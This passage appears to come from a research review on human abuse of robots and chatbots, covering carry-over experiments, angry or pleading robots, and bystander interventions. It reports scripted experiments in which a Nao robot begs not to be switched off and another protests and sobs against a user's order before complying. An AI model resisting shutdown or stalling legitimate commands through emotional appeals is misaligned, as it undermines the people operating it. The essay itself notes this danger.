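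In *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot* (2008), Blay Whitby asked designers whether it is acceptable to treat human-like machines in ways that would be wrong with humans, and whether they may try to "design out" abuse. He wanted professional codes to answer these questions. A policy for responding to abuse is one way of designing it out, so anyone who writes one has already taken the position that designers may try.

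Robert Sparrow argues in *Virtue and Vice in Our Relationships with Robots* (2021) that cruelty to a robot can reflect badly on someone even though kindness to a robot does not reflect well on them. In his view, virtue requires seeing a situation correctly, and a person who comforts a machine that can't be comforted has misread it. Vice doesn't require this, so taking pleasure in a convincing show of suffering can be a fault even if nobody suffers. His claim is about a person's present character, so an experiment that found no carry-over to people would not refute it. One objection is that if a robot is the wrong sort of thing to be kind to, it may also be the wrong sort of thing to be cruel to, and someone who smashes one may just like breaking things.

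In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson argues that robots are tools that people build and own, and that treating them as persons takes attention and resources away from actual people. Her view suggests making machines look and sound less like persons, so that users don't feel there is anyone to insult. This would rule out most of the protests and displays of hurt feelings that designers have tried. The approach is attractive for a spreadsheet assistant, but it would leave little of a companion, whose appeal depends on seeming like somebody. The tool view would also need revising if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own.

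### Experiments on carry-over

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, distinguish two forms carry-over could take. In *relief*, a user who shouts at a chatbot gets the anger out and is nicer to people afterwards. In *practice*, the user learns that shouting has no consequences and does it more to people. Guingrich and Graziano propose that carry-over happens because a machine that seems conscious activates the same mental model people use for each other.

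They think mistreating machines is more likely to be practice for mistreating people than a harmless way to vent. Research on catharsis has found that venting aggression doesn't reduce it and can increase it. They also cite a study that followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. Children who gave the device loud commands sometimes took an aggressive tone with friends and family, and one parent said their son shouted when ignored because Google responded to shouting. This fits the practice theory, but the children may have learned to be loud rather than cruel. The study also had no comparison group of similar families without an assistant, so it is hard to know how much the boy would have shouted anyway.

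In the most direct experiment on hostility, *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), American supervisors worked on two writing and advice tasks with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise it, blame it and tell it to be ashamed, express anger at it, or stay neutral. Participants then answered an email from a fictional subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten an important test before a product launch. Two raters scored 151 replies without knowing which group each came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, replies from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08 for hostility, against 1.21 from those who had praised it, and also expressed more disappointment.

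Bernays and colleagues report more hostility after people blamed ChatGPT than after they praised it, but no difference between blame and neutral. The praise may therefore have made people kinder without the blame making anyone harsher, so the comparison doesn't support their description of people becoming more hostile after blaming ChatGPT. They report no such effect for anger, although anger is closer to most real abuse. Participants who blamed ChatGPT had also just spent several minutes writing reproaches as instructed, and then received a message that invited another, so some may have continued in the same style. The experiment does show that the tone someone takes with a chatbot can affect an email they write to a person a few minutes later.

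*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger pair of experiments in which participants spent two and a half minutes working with a partner to write a funny caption for a picture. Some believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex, but it was always GPT-4. Participants then rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption lower, even when they believed Taylor would never see the ratings.

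The first study had 500 participants, and the second recruited 761 and analysed 526. The effect was small both times, between 0.21 and 0.24 of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who had talked to an "AI" would give a lower mark than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 or 57 times in 100. During the first task, the "AI" group had been more demanding and less warm, though no less polite. Tey and colleagues think this demanding attitude carried over to the rating. However, they did not assign anyone to be demanding and had no group that worked alone, so the difference could also have arisen because chatting with "Alex" put people in a generous mood. Participants weren't asked to be abusive, and they gave the rating straight after the task, so the result doesn't show a lasting change in character.

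Only one of these experiments lasted weeks rather than minutes, and it tested ordinary use, not abuse. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on users' social health or relationships, but those who saw it as more human-like reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. This measure relies on people's own impressions and doesn't distinguish good effects from bad. The trial also couldn't assign people to see Replika as human-like, so the link may arise because people who want company both see the app as more human-like and notice more effects from it.

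In the 2024 theory, carry-over depends on the machine seeming like a person, but in Tey and colleagues' experiments, believing that the partner was not a person led to the harsher judgments. Both could be true if people start out more demanding with machines and then carry that over more strongly when the machine seems human, but nobody has tested this combination. Guingrich and Graziano also cite a finding that fits Bryson's view. People who watched a robot dance, which made it seem more human, were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched a robot move objects.

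### Why a correlation can't settle it, and what could

The Twitter study found that people who abuse robots are more abusive in general, but this doesn't show that abusing robots makes people more abusive. Suppose that ten people in a hundred insult both chatbots and colleagues, and the other ninety insult neither. Insulting a chatbot would then perfectly predict insulting a colleague. If a vicious temper caused both, a chatbot that stopped all ten from insulting it would not protect their colleagues. The correlation would be the same if insulting chatbots had made the ten abusive to people.

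Arnold Arluke and colleagues (1999) compared the criminal records of 153 people who had abused animals with those of 153 others. The abusers were much more likely to have committed violent crimes, but the animal abuse did not generally come before the violence, as it would if abusing animals led to violence. The researchers concluded that animal abuse was one part of a broader pattern of antisocial behaviour. This finding is compatible with Kant's argument, since cruelty could still make some people worse. But the link usually thought to support his argument is weak evidence for it, and there is even less evidence about robots.

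Settling the question requires a randomised experiment, because people who choose to abuse machines may already differ in temperament from those who don't. It would be better to recruit people who already insult chatbots and randomise how the chatbot responds than to order people to insult one every day for months, which would be unpleasant and artificial. One group's chatbot would ignore the insults and keep helping, while the other's would set a boundary or pause. If the second approach reduced the insults, researchers could see whether those users also became kinder to people. They would have to include everyone they had assigned in the analysis, even users who quit the stricter chatbot, since those users might be the most hostile.

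Researchers should ask people who don't know which assistant a user has, such as colleagues or housemates, how that user treats others. They should ask before the study, during it and some weeks after it ends. They should also measure how much of a mind each user sees in the assistant, to test whether that strengthens the effect. A stricter assistant could irritate users enough to make them ruder to others for a while, so the early results might mislead.

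Such a study would have to be large. By a standard rule, each of two equal groups needs about 15.7/d² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. For an effect of 0.2, close to what Tey and colleagues found, that is about 390 people per group. Bernays and colleagues had roughly 38 per group, enough to reliably detect only an effect of about 0.64 or larger. The Replika trial, with about 90, could have missed an effect of 0.2, so its null result doesn't rule out a small one. Even 390 would be too few if the stricter policy stopped only some of the insults, because users who never changed would dilute the effect. The companies that run the chatbots have the easiest access to that many hostile users, and can change the response policy without asking anyone to behave badly.

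## Robots that get angry, plead or protest

Nishiwaki and colleagues at Kyoto University tested whether a display of anger would stop a child from blocking a patrol robot, since asking had failed in the Osaka mall and escaping interrupts a robot's work. People commonly get angry when someone keeps obstructing them. According to one theory, anger evolved to signal that others are showing us too little respect. If so, a child should understand an angry robot without explanation.

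### Three kinds of anger

To work out what an angry robot might do, the researchers showed ten members of their laboratory videos of children abusing the robot in the mall and asked how they would react in its place. Some said they would startle the children with loud, violent behaviour. Others said they would ignore them as far as possible, or ask the children why they were doing it and try to talk them out of it. After some role-play, the researchers turned these answers into three displays for Robovie.

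| Anger | Movement | Voice | Typical line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furious | Turns left and right on the spot and swings an arm, as if to shake someone off | Louder, faster, higher | "Get out of the way, now!" |
| Quiet | Looks down and moves an arm as if swinging a clenched fist | Louder, lower | "I am really getting angry, do not bother me!" |
| Scolding | Points at the child with a lecturing hand | Slightly louder | A long sentence about how bullying is rarely fun for the victim |

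The researchers made the scolding lines slightly too difficult for a child so that the robot would seem intelligent, because students in Bartneck and Hu's hammer experiment had hit the "smart" robots less often. In an online survey, 112 adults rated all three displays as angrier than a calm version of the robot.

### How long it takes to make the robot angry

The robot's software keeps an anger score between 0 and 100. The score rises by 2 points a second while someone stands in the robot's way and falls by 0.5 points a second otherwise. Below 65, the robot calmly asks the person to move. From 65 it shows milder anger, with weaker gestures and a smaller change of voice than in the full display, which starts at 95.

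If the score starts at zero, a child has to block the robot for 65/2 = 32.5 seconds to see mild anger and 95/2 = 47.5 seconds to see the full display. The score falls more slowly than it rises because human anger also fades more slowly than it builds. If the score has reached 100 when the child steps aside, the robot stays in full anger for another 10 seconds and is calm again 70 seconds after the child moved.

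A child can't reset the robot by briefly stepping aside. A child who blocks it for 30 seconds raises the score to 60. If they step away for 10 seconds, the score falls only to 55, and when they come back the robot shows mild anger after 5 seconds instead of 32.5. To keep the score from climbing, a child would have to spend at least four seconds out of the robot's way for every second spent blocking it.

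### What the furious robot changed

The experiment included 23 children aged seven to nine. Each child did arithmetic for six minutes and then took a six-minute break in a room where Robovie was driving back and forth. They did this four times, once with each kind of anger and once with a calm robot that only repeated its request to move. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a different robot.

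Few children will spontaneously obstruct a robot four times in one afternoon, so the researchers encouraged them. A student assistant who didn't know the hypotheses stood in front of the robot and invited the child to try it too. Once the child had seen the robot's strongest reaction, the assistant sat down in a corner and said the child was free to do anything. The researchers then counted how many times the child obstructed the robot.

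Children obstructed the furious robot an average of 2.91 times, 37% less than the 4.65 times for the calm one (p = .011). The number of obstructions did not differ significantly from calm when the robot showed quiet or scolding anger. None of the displays significantly affected the total time children spent in the robot's way (p = .179).

The furious display had no clear effect on how long children blocked the robot. This matters to the robot's owner because one four-minute blockage delays a patrol more than five ten-second ones. Nishiwaki and colleagues noticed that a few children stood in front of the robot for very long periods whatever it did. These cases make the averages noisy, so the experiment could have missed a real effect on time. But these children are also the ones a mall would most want to deter, and the display doesn't seem to have worked on them.

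The result also doesn't show that fury works better than scolding. The furious robot did significantly better than the calm one and the scolding robot didn't (p = .158), but the difference between furious and scolding wasn't significant either. Scolding might have a moderate effect that an experiment with 23 children was too small to detect. There is less reason to expect an effect from quiet anger, since its comparison with calm gave a p-value of 1.

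The count began after the child had seen the full display, so the experiment mainly tests whether children go back to a robot they know will get angry. It provides less evidence about whether anger would make a child who has never seen it stop blocking the robot, as the robot in the mall would have needed.

### Scary, but also amusing

In interviews afterwards, nine children called the furious robot scary, compared with seven for the scolding robot, five for the quiet one and none for the calm one. Fourteen described the calm robot as kind or polite. The researchers suspect that fury worked because it frightened the children, but they didn't measure fear, and only two more children called the furious robot scary than the scolding one. The furious robot may also have worked because it turned from side to side and swung its arm, which makes standing in front of it less comfortable.

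Thirteen of the 23 children said they were curious about the robot's behaviour or amused by it. One said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say." Another found it "a little amusing" that the robot was getting angry. One child lay down in front of the robot and pretended to sleep. Fifteen thought that at least some of the robots looked troubled, but only four said they felt sorry for them. One child said curiosity came first.

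The robot's design may have encouraged this curiosity. The researchers wrote several lines for each kind of anger so that the robot would not become repetitive, and they made the anger build in stages. A child who wants to hear what the robot will say next has a reason to stay, because waiting produces new lines and, after 47.5 seconds, a new level of anger. A robot with one dull angry sentence might get better results, even though it would seem less like a person.

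Another child said, "Robots do not hit, but a person might." When the robot's score reaches 100, it just keeps shouting. Each child spent only six minutes with the furious robot, but a child who passes it every Saturday would have time to learn that nothing else happens. The effect would probably fade unless the anger had a consequence, such as a call to staff.

The setting was also artificial, which could have made the robot's anger more or less effective. In the mall, abuse got worse when other children joined in, and a group might find a furious robot much funnier than a lone child would. An adult had also invited these children to obstruct the robot, so they may have had little sense that they were misbehaving. The researchers compare this to Albert Bandura's experiments, in which children copied adults who attacked a doll. They defend the setup by saying that most children paid almost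 no attention to the student once left alone, and that children in the mall also started abusing the robot after seeing someone else do it. Two of the children said the robot did not look like it was really patrolling.

### Sparky, and why sadness can backfire

Sparky, a social robot that Scheeff and co-authors described in 2000, partly inspired the angry Robovie. Boys were sometimes aggressive towards Sparky. According to Nishiwaki and colleagues, angry expressions reduced the aggression, while other emotional expressions tended to make it worse. The evidence is anecdotal, and elsewhere in their paper they describe the success as limited.

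But some people responded with compassion when Sparky displayed sadness, nervousness or fear, as Aike Horstmann and colleagues note in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. Its displays of fear seem to have softened some visitors and encouraged others, who were already being aggressive.

Other machines have shown anger with modest success. Some early tour-guide robots showed angry faces when visitors kept blocking them. In a negotiation experiment by Celso de Melo and co-authors, people conceded more to a virtual agent that showed anger than to one with a happy face. But a boy teasing a robot lacks a negotiator's reason to care if the other side is annoyed, because he doesn't need a deal or anything else from it.

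### Objecting to an order

Experiments on robots that show distress or plead have mostly involved people who had no wish to hurt the robot. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University published the best-known experiment on robots protesting orders in 2014. Participants thought they were testing whether a small Nao robot could understand spoken commands, such as an order to knock down one of three towers of aluminium cans. They had just watched the robot finish building the red tower and express pride in it.

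The first time a participant ordered the robot to knock down the red tower, it replied, "But I just built the red tower." On the second order, the robot said that it had worked really hard on the tower. On the third, it said "Please, no," knelt and made sobbing noises. If the participant gave the order a fourth time, the robot shuffled over with its head down and obeyed. About half of the participants spared the red tower when the robot protested, and none did when it didn't.

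Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, tested whether this depended on the robot's voice. They repeated the procedure with 42 students. Half heard the robot speak as before, and the other half read its words on a laptop screen, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. Eight of the 21 students who heard the protest spared the tower, as did 11 of the 21 who read it.

The difference was not significant, and with such small samples, a rough 95% interval runs from 44 percentage points in favour of writing to 16 in favour of speech. Briggs and colleagues nevertheless suggest that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, although their own counts point the other way. It is safer to conclude that a protest can work without a voice. That is encouraging for designers of text chatbots, but the robot in the written version was still in the room and knelt with its head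 in its hands.

The students' reasons differed more than their actions. Ten of the 11 who spared the tower after a written protest said they did so because the robot was reluctant, and one mentioned the crying posture. Of the six who gave a reason after a spoken protest, four mentioned the robot's emotion. In earlier versions of the experiment, it made no difference whether the tower belonged to the robot taking the order or to another robot, and the robot's appearance mattered little. So people may be responding largely to the objection and the reason given for it, and the tears may add less than expected.

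Participants also lost almost nothing by giving in and sparing the red tower. They had to knock down only one tower to complete the task, and there were two others, although the experimenter had said that knocking down more would be better. It is much harder for a machine to talk people out of something they want to do.

### Begging to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues had 85 participants, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would stay dark.

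Thirteen of 43 people (30%) left the robot on when it begged to stay on, compared with one of 42 (2%) when it was silent. Those who switched it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds if it had begged and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. Begging explained about 13% of the variation in waiting time that other factors didn't explain (a partial eta squared of .13), which researchers would usually call a medium to large effect.

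Almost all of the extra waiting came from the half of participants who had talked with a businesslike robot that recorded their answers. The other half had talked with a chatty robot that joked and described its birthday plans. Begging raised the average wait from 4.3 to 14.4 seconds after the businesslike conversation, but only from 5.1 to 6.2 seconds after the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the reverse. They think people were puzzled by an outburst from a robot that had shown no emotion, and needed time to make sense of it. Waits after the businesslike conversation also varied greatly, so a few very long ones may have pulled the average up.

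Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Some also gave reasons unrelated to sympathy. Two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. People keen on technology waited longer when the robot begged, perhaps because they were curious about what it would do next. Some of those ten seconds may therefore reflect the same curiosity that kept children standing in front of Robovie.

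The finding most relevant to abuse is that participants with strongly negative attitudes toward robots switched the robot off about as quickly whether or not they had heard it beg. This analysis excludes everyone who left the robot on, so it can't rule out that begging persuaded a few of these participants not to switch it off at all. But it suggests that pleading works best on people who were already inclined to be kind.

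### The same robot among strangers

*Too good to be true* reports what happened when a Nao robot objected to the behaviour of people who had not volunteered for an experiment. The robot stood on a table in a New Zealand university and offered free cookies to passers-by. Twenty-one people took cookies without waiting for an offer, and nine touched the robot uninvited. Eight of those nine repeatedly pressed its power button.

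The robot said "Do not touch me" when someone touched it, and it told people who stole cookies not to take one without its permission. Two people quickly walked away. Most of the others were amused and touched it more, and the experimenters had to step in to stop them.

In both this study and Horstmann's, a Nao objected to what someone was doing and its power button was within reach. Some of Horstmann's laboratory participants would not press the button even though they had permission, while some passers-by in the corridor pressed it repeatedly for fun. The wording of the objections may explain part of the contrast, since Horstmann's robot pleaded and the other gave a short order. Differences between the people probably explain more. Horstmann's participants had worked with their robot for ten minutes and knew that cameras were recording them. The passers-by had no history with theirs, many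 were in groups, and anyone who pressed the button had already decided to bother it.

There was no silent robot for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the offenders would have carried on anyway. But their amusement fits the idea that a protest can reward abuse, as Shelly's shortest retreats also seemed to do.

### When a protest deters and when it rewards

A protest gives people a reason to stop, because they may feel pity, fear or embarrassment, but it is also the kind of reaction that curious children in the mall were hoping for. It mainly discourages someone who wants to finish a task or be a decent guest, but a better protest may reward someone who came for a reaction even more. Some of the children in the Kyoto experiment were both scared and curious, which may be why fury reduced their visits without stopping them.

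This would explain why anger helped with Sparky when sadness didn't. A robot's sadness shows an aggressive boy that he has succeeded, and only sympathy might stop him. An angry robot can also make him worry about what it will do to him. This advantage depends on his not knowing that the robot will do nothing, so it should be largest at a first meeting and with young children, who are presumably easier to fool than adults.

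To test whether a robot's protests attract abuse, researchers could give one group a robot that protests with a single flat sentence and another group a robot with a dozen lively ones, then count how often people come back to abuse it. If the protests are the attraction, the robot with the flat sentence should have fewer repeat offenders. A robot could also respond by withdrawing affection. Nishiwaki and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Gallego Pérez and co-authors with "love withdrawal", a disciplining style in which parents respond to bad behaviour by withholding affection, which showed some potential against the abuse of a robot. This only works if the child wants the robot's affection.

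Even a protest that fails to move the abuser may move someone watching, but that calls for a different test.

### Whether a robot should frighten people

The practical case for anger is that it may stop abuse before it causes harm. A child who pushes over a heavy robot may break it or hurt someone, and briefly frightening the child is better than that. Nishiwaki and colleagues also point out that we accept anger in animals. We would not be surprised if a dog growled when we kept poking it. Designers already give robots cheerful voices and other signs of emotion, so it is not obvious why they should rule out only anger.

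They add that letting children abuse a robot could make them more tolerant of bullying, and suggest that a school might allow a robot to show limited anger if parents and teachers agreed. The argument about bullying is weaker, because nobody has shown that mistreating robots makes children treat each other worse. It can also be used against angry robots. If children copy what they see, as they did in Bandura's experiments, a robot that shouts until people move teaches them that shouting works.

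The opposite view is that robots should never frighten people, even if nothing else stops the abuse, and that we should teach children to leave robots alone as we teach them not to torment animals. A strong reason to take this view seriously is that a robot can mistake a harmless child for an abuser. The Kyoto robot treated anyone who stood in front of it as an obstruction, so a deaf child who missed its requests, or a shy one who froze, would face the full display after 47.5 seconds. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the child was badly frightened.

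Nishiwaki's group accepts that a real robot should get angry much more slowly than theirs did, and only after trying other methods. Waiting would spare some innocent children, but it would also give others time to join in the abuse. A robot that works among small children should probably lean toward patience and call an adult instead of getting angry.

Designers who dislike faking emotions could also try having robots give orders without saying they are angry. The furious robot typically ordered people to get out of the way, which a blocked robot can honestly say. The quiet robot said it was getting angry and had no detectable effect. If the furious robot's effect came mostly from its volume, movement and clear order, a robot could be firm without claiming to be angry.

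Pleading is harder to defend on these grounds, because a robot that says it is scared of the dark is presumably saying something false. Pleading also makes it harder for people to bring themselves to switch the robot off, which could be dangerous if it were overheating or about to run into someone. It mostly burdens considerate people, such as the eight who left a Nao running because they felt sorry for it.

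## What onlookers do when a robot is mistreated

When a robot pleads or shows anger, it is addressing the abuser. Often someone else is watching, who can object, join in or walk past. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) cites research on human bullying in which peers stepped in during 20 to 25% of episodes. Among elementary school children, this stopped the bullying more than half the time. If a robot could prompt the same help, it wouldn't have to persuade or frighten the abuser by itself.

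### A toy robot on its side

Tan's group tested the idea with Cozmo, a small toy robot that makes noises but doesn't speak. Each of 48 adults sat at a table with Cozmo and a man who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. The two people took turns learning Braille letters on a tablet, and the experimenter left the room so her presence wouldn't restrain anyone. The accomplice got answers wrong on purpose and vented his frustration on the robot. He first called it a "stupid toy", and by the end he had lifted it, shaken it and knocked it over.

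For a third of the participants, Cozmo ignored the mistreatment. For another third, it looked sad, lowered its head and stopped responding for 15 seconds, about as long as Shelly's withdrawal. For the rest, it played sad animations at first and angry ones later.

Nobody told the accomplice outright to stop. But 45 of the 48 onlookers set the robot upright, 38 of them in front of him, after about seven seconds on average. Twenty-seven discouraged him verbally, mostly with casual comments or by asking why he was angry. One of the firmest remarks was "You probably shouldn't do that." Sixteen people moved the robot, and the researchers think many of them wanted to get it away from him.

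The figure of 45 overstates how many people were defending the robot. When participants explained why they had helped, 18 mentioned feeling bad for it, but 14 mentioned wanting it to work and six mentioned a wish for order. Nine did not want it to break, including one who had no money to repair it. Of the 21 people who said they had not intervened, 19 had set the robot upright, so they evidently didn't regard this as taking its side. The number who spoke up, 27, is a better estimate of how many opposed the abuse.

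The abuse looked worse to participants when Cozmo shut down. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 when it shut down, 5.13 when it reacted emotionally and 5.06 when it ignored the abuse. The accomplice followed the same script each time, so the insults presumably seemed crueller because they had a visible result. Participants also reported more distress after the shutdown (5.71) than after the emotional reaction (4.46). According to the paper's discussion, the shutdown was also more distressing than no reaction, but the results section reports no significant difference between the two.

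The robot's response had no significant effect on how many people stepped in, but this is only weak evidence that the response makes no difference. Almost everyone set the robot upright, so a response could hardly have increased that number. With only 16 people per response, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference in how many spoke up, such as 50% versus 92%.

Five participants complained that the robot was annoying, and all of them had seen the emotional version, which made angry noises. Tan and colleagues suggest that anger may also have made Cozmo look able to defend itself. A designer who makes a robot act angry to deter an abuser may therefore lose some of the bystanders' sympathy for the robot.

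The researchers also had Cozmo look happy at right answers and sad at wrong ones in the Braille test for half of the participants, and show no reaction to the answers for the other half. More people said afterwards that they had intervened when the robot reacted to the answers (17 of 24) than when it didn't (10 of 24). But in the video recordings, twelve people moved the indifferent robot and only four moved the responsive one. Comments about the abuse also tended to be more common with the indifferent robot. The researchers suspect that people found it easier to move a robot that had no part in the task. The mismatch shows that people's own reports of helping a robot are a poor substitute for observing what they do.

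### When other robots look sad

Marynel Vázquez, one of the researchers on that experiment, later led a group at Yale that placed other robots alongside the abused one. Connolly, Mocz and colleagues (2020), in *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment*, had 30 people build structures out of wooden blocks with an accomplice and three Cozmo robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes the procedure. A yellow Cozmo sometimes made mistakes, and the accomplice called it "stupid", pushed its head down, shook it and eventually threw it across the table. Each time, the yellow robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. The other two robots either did nothing or turned towards it and played sad animations.

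Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. Some were blunter than anyone in the first experiment, saying things like "Don't do that." According to the Yale Daily News, some people acted before the abuse happened, for example by changing how the group did the task so that the robot would not provoke the accomplice again.

Participants acted differently when the other robots looked sad, but they gave similar ratings of the mistreatment and of their own empathy either way. In the earlier experiment, Cozmo's shutdown changed people's feelings but had no measurable effect on their actions. A designer therefore can't assume that a response that upsets onlookers will also get them to help.

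Vázquez's group offered three explanations. People may have felt empathy without noticing it. The robots' sadness may have made the accomplice seem like an outsider, who was easier to confront. The third explanation is *conformity by omission*, in which people don't do something they normally would because nobody else in the group is doing it. When two robots carried on with their blocks, participants may have concluded that throwing the third was nothing to worry about.

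Conformity by omission matters to anyone who runs several robots in one place because, if it is right, a robot that doesn't react when someone kicks its neighbour discourages people from helping. On the other two explanations, an unresponsive robot does no harm, and a sad one gives people another reason to act. Connolly and colleagues compared sad robots with unresponsive ones, which can't show which explanation is right. A third group, in which the yellow robot worked alone, would help. If people defended a lone robot about as often as one with sad companions, the unresponsive companions probably discouraged people from helping.

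In the sad version, the accomplice seems to have pointed out, after throwing the robot, that the other robots "looked sad for him". This remark came close to inviting onlookers to object, so it may explain part of the effect that the researchers attribute to the other robots.

Vázquez told IEEE Spectrum that it's better for a mistreated robot to look sad and shut down for a few seconds than to react more emotionally or not at all. The 2018 results support this if the aim is to make people notice the abuse. They don't show that this response gets the robot more help, and the 2020 experiment couldn't test that because the yellow robot always shut down.

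### Noticing mistreatment and calling it wrong

People notice mistreatment of a robot more readily than mistreatment of a computer. In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017), 80 people in groups of three or four chose what to take on a lifeboat. Either a Nao robot or a computer with a similar face on its screen took down their answers, got two of them wrong and apologised. An accomplice in the group responded neutrally or insulted it, saying things such as "This robot is stupid."

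Participants reported more mistreatment and more sympathy when a man insulted a robot than when he insulted a computer. They also thought the insulted robot had more emotion than a robot he treated neutrally, although both robots followed the same script.

The robot's body may not explain the whole difference. When Nao apologised, it hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears, which a computer can't do. Carlson and colleagues also analysed the 80 participants as if they were independent, but those in the same group had watched the same scene together. Each version had only about six groups, so one or two sensitive groups could have shifted the averages.

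Carlson's main question and Tan's ratings both defined mistreatment as behaviour meant to insult, belittle or damage. Someone can agree that a man meant to insult a toy without thinking the insult was wrong. Bartneck and Keijsers asked 127 viewers directly how acceptable the behaviour was, on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The viewers watched clips from a special-effects video in which people kick, taunt and shoot at a humanoid robot. The robot was a computer animation laid over an actor's movements, so half of the viewers could watch the same abuse happen to the actor.

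Viewers rated the abuse at 2.53 when the victim was a robot and 2.40 when it was a human, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant. Bartneck and Keijsers had excluded 39 people who found the clips unrealistic or had seen them before. When they included these people, abuse of the robot looked slightly more acceptable, but the difference was still not significant (p = .076).

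Viewers judged the robot more harshly than the human when the victim fought back, by tearing a hockey stick from a tormentor's hands and later by hitting and kicking. They rated the acceptability of the human's retaliation at 3.74, close to "discretionary", and the robot's at 2.99, which is "frowned upon". They also rated the robot's retaliation as more abusive, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in acceptability. That doesn't explain much, since calling an act "abusive" is nearly the same as calling it "unacceptable".

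Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think a robot deserves protection but has no right to defend itself, much as we object to cruelty to animals but still own and sell them. They cite an experiment in which children saw a researcher shut a robot called Robovie in a closet despite its protests. Just over half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. Viewers may instead have expected a metal machine to hit harder than a man, and so judged the danger rather than the robot's rights. On either explanation, onlookers would probably turn against a robot that hits back, even after long provocation. The viewers were not asked to judge a robot that only returned an insult.

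People can also condemn abuse without being willing to stop it. Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, showed people videos in which a robot or a person was bullied. Most described the bullying as wrong or immoral in both cases, but they were less willing to intervene for the robot. One of Tan's participants did not want others to judge them "for caring about the robot", which may be a common reason for not intervening.

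### Whom the abuse upsets

How onlookers feel depends a good deal on who they are. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions* (2022), Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed each of 417 people one of four 11-second videos. In each video, a man pushed a victim against a table and then suffocated them with a plastic bag and a rope. The victim was a man, a woman, or a Nao robot that the researchers presented as male or female.

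Viewers felt more distress and sympathy when the victim was human. This differs from the near-equal moral judgements in Bartneck and Keijsers's experiment, but both results could easily be right, because people can find two acts equally wrong and still be more upset by one. The act also matters, since suffocation would kill a person but does nothing to a robot, which doesn't breathe. It is therefore a little surprising that the robot videos upset anyone.

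Women and nonbinary viewers reported more distress and sympathy than men did, whoever the victim was. Viewers were also more distressed when the victim looked female, which matters when abuse is sexist, because bystanders may learn from that abuse too. Men found the robot's suffocation more amusing than other viewers did, by about 0.64 standard deviations, while the gender gap in amusement at the human victims was not significant. The researchers acknowledge that men may just be more willing to admit laughing at a robot, or less willing to admit being upset.

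People who had experienced more psychological aggression in relationships over the past year were also more distressed by the videos. Viewers with more hostile sexist attitudes, or more support for social hierarchy, felt less sympathy and more amusement. Yet they credited the victim with more capacity to feel, so their lower sympathy can't come simply from thinking that nobody was hurt. These are correlations from a young, mostly Hispanic sample at one university, and Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2023) call the study exploratory in the published version.

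Garcia Goo's group wants robots to respond in ways that spare observers distress without seeming to condone the abuse. Tan's results suggest that these aims can conflict. The shutdown made the mistreatment hardest to overlook but also distressed people more than the emotional reaction did. If past victims are the most sensitive, a robot that dramatises its suffering may gain defenders but distress those victims.

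A robot's appearance also seems to matter. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos: a man breaking the legs off a spider-like robot, people kicking a two-legged robot until it fell, or people shoving and taunting a robot made by Unitree. The *uncanny valley* is the idea that people find machines that look almost human creepy, and the researchers wanted to know whether creepiness would also make viewers care less.

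| Viewers' reaction | Spider | Two-legged | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions, counted by webcam | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers found the two-legged robot the creepiest, but they were just as angry on its behalf as on the Unitree's. Yang and colleagues conclude that human-like features lead people to protect robots, and they advise designers to use such features where abuse is likely. They describe guilt as significantly higher for both of the more human-like robots, but in their table the difference between the Unitree and the spider falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The webcam result also depends on few people. Viewers averaged 0.16 angry expressions each, so at most about one in six showed any.

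A more basic problem is that each robot was mistreated in a different way. Regardless of how the robots look, kicking one until it falls resembles a playground beating, while pulling the legs off a mechanical spider may not. The paper also describes the Unitree inconsistently, as humanoid when it covers the videos and as four-legged when it reports what viewers wrote. The comments still show something about how people think. Viewers of the spider often discussed damage to property, and one wrote that "property law" already protects robots. Viewers of the two-legged robot more often condemned the people kicking it. But the viewers were watching videos and had no chance to protect a robot, so the advice to designers goes further than the evidence.

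### Onlookers who copy

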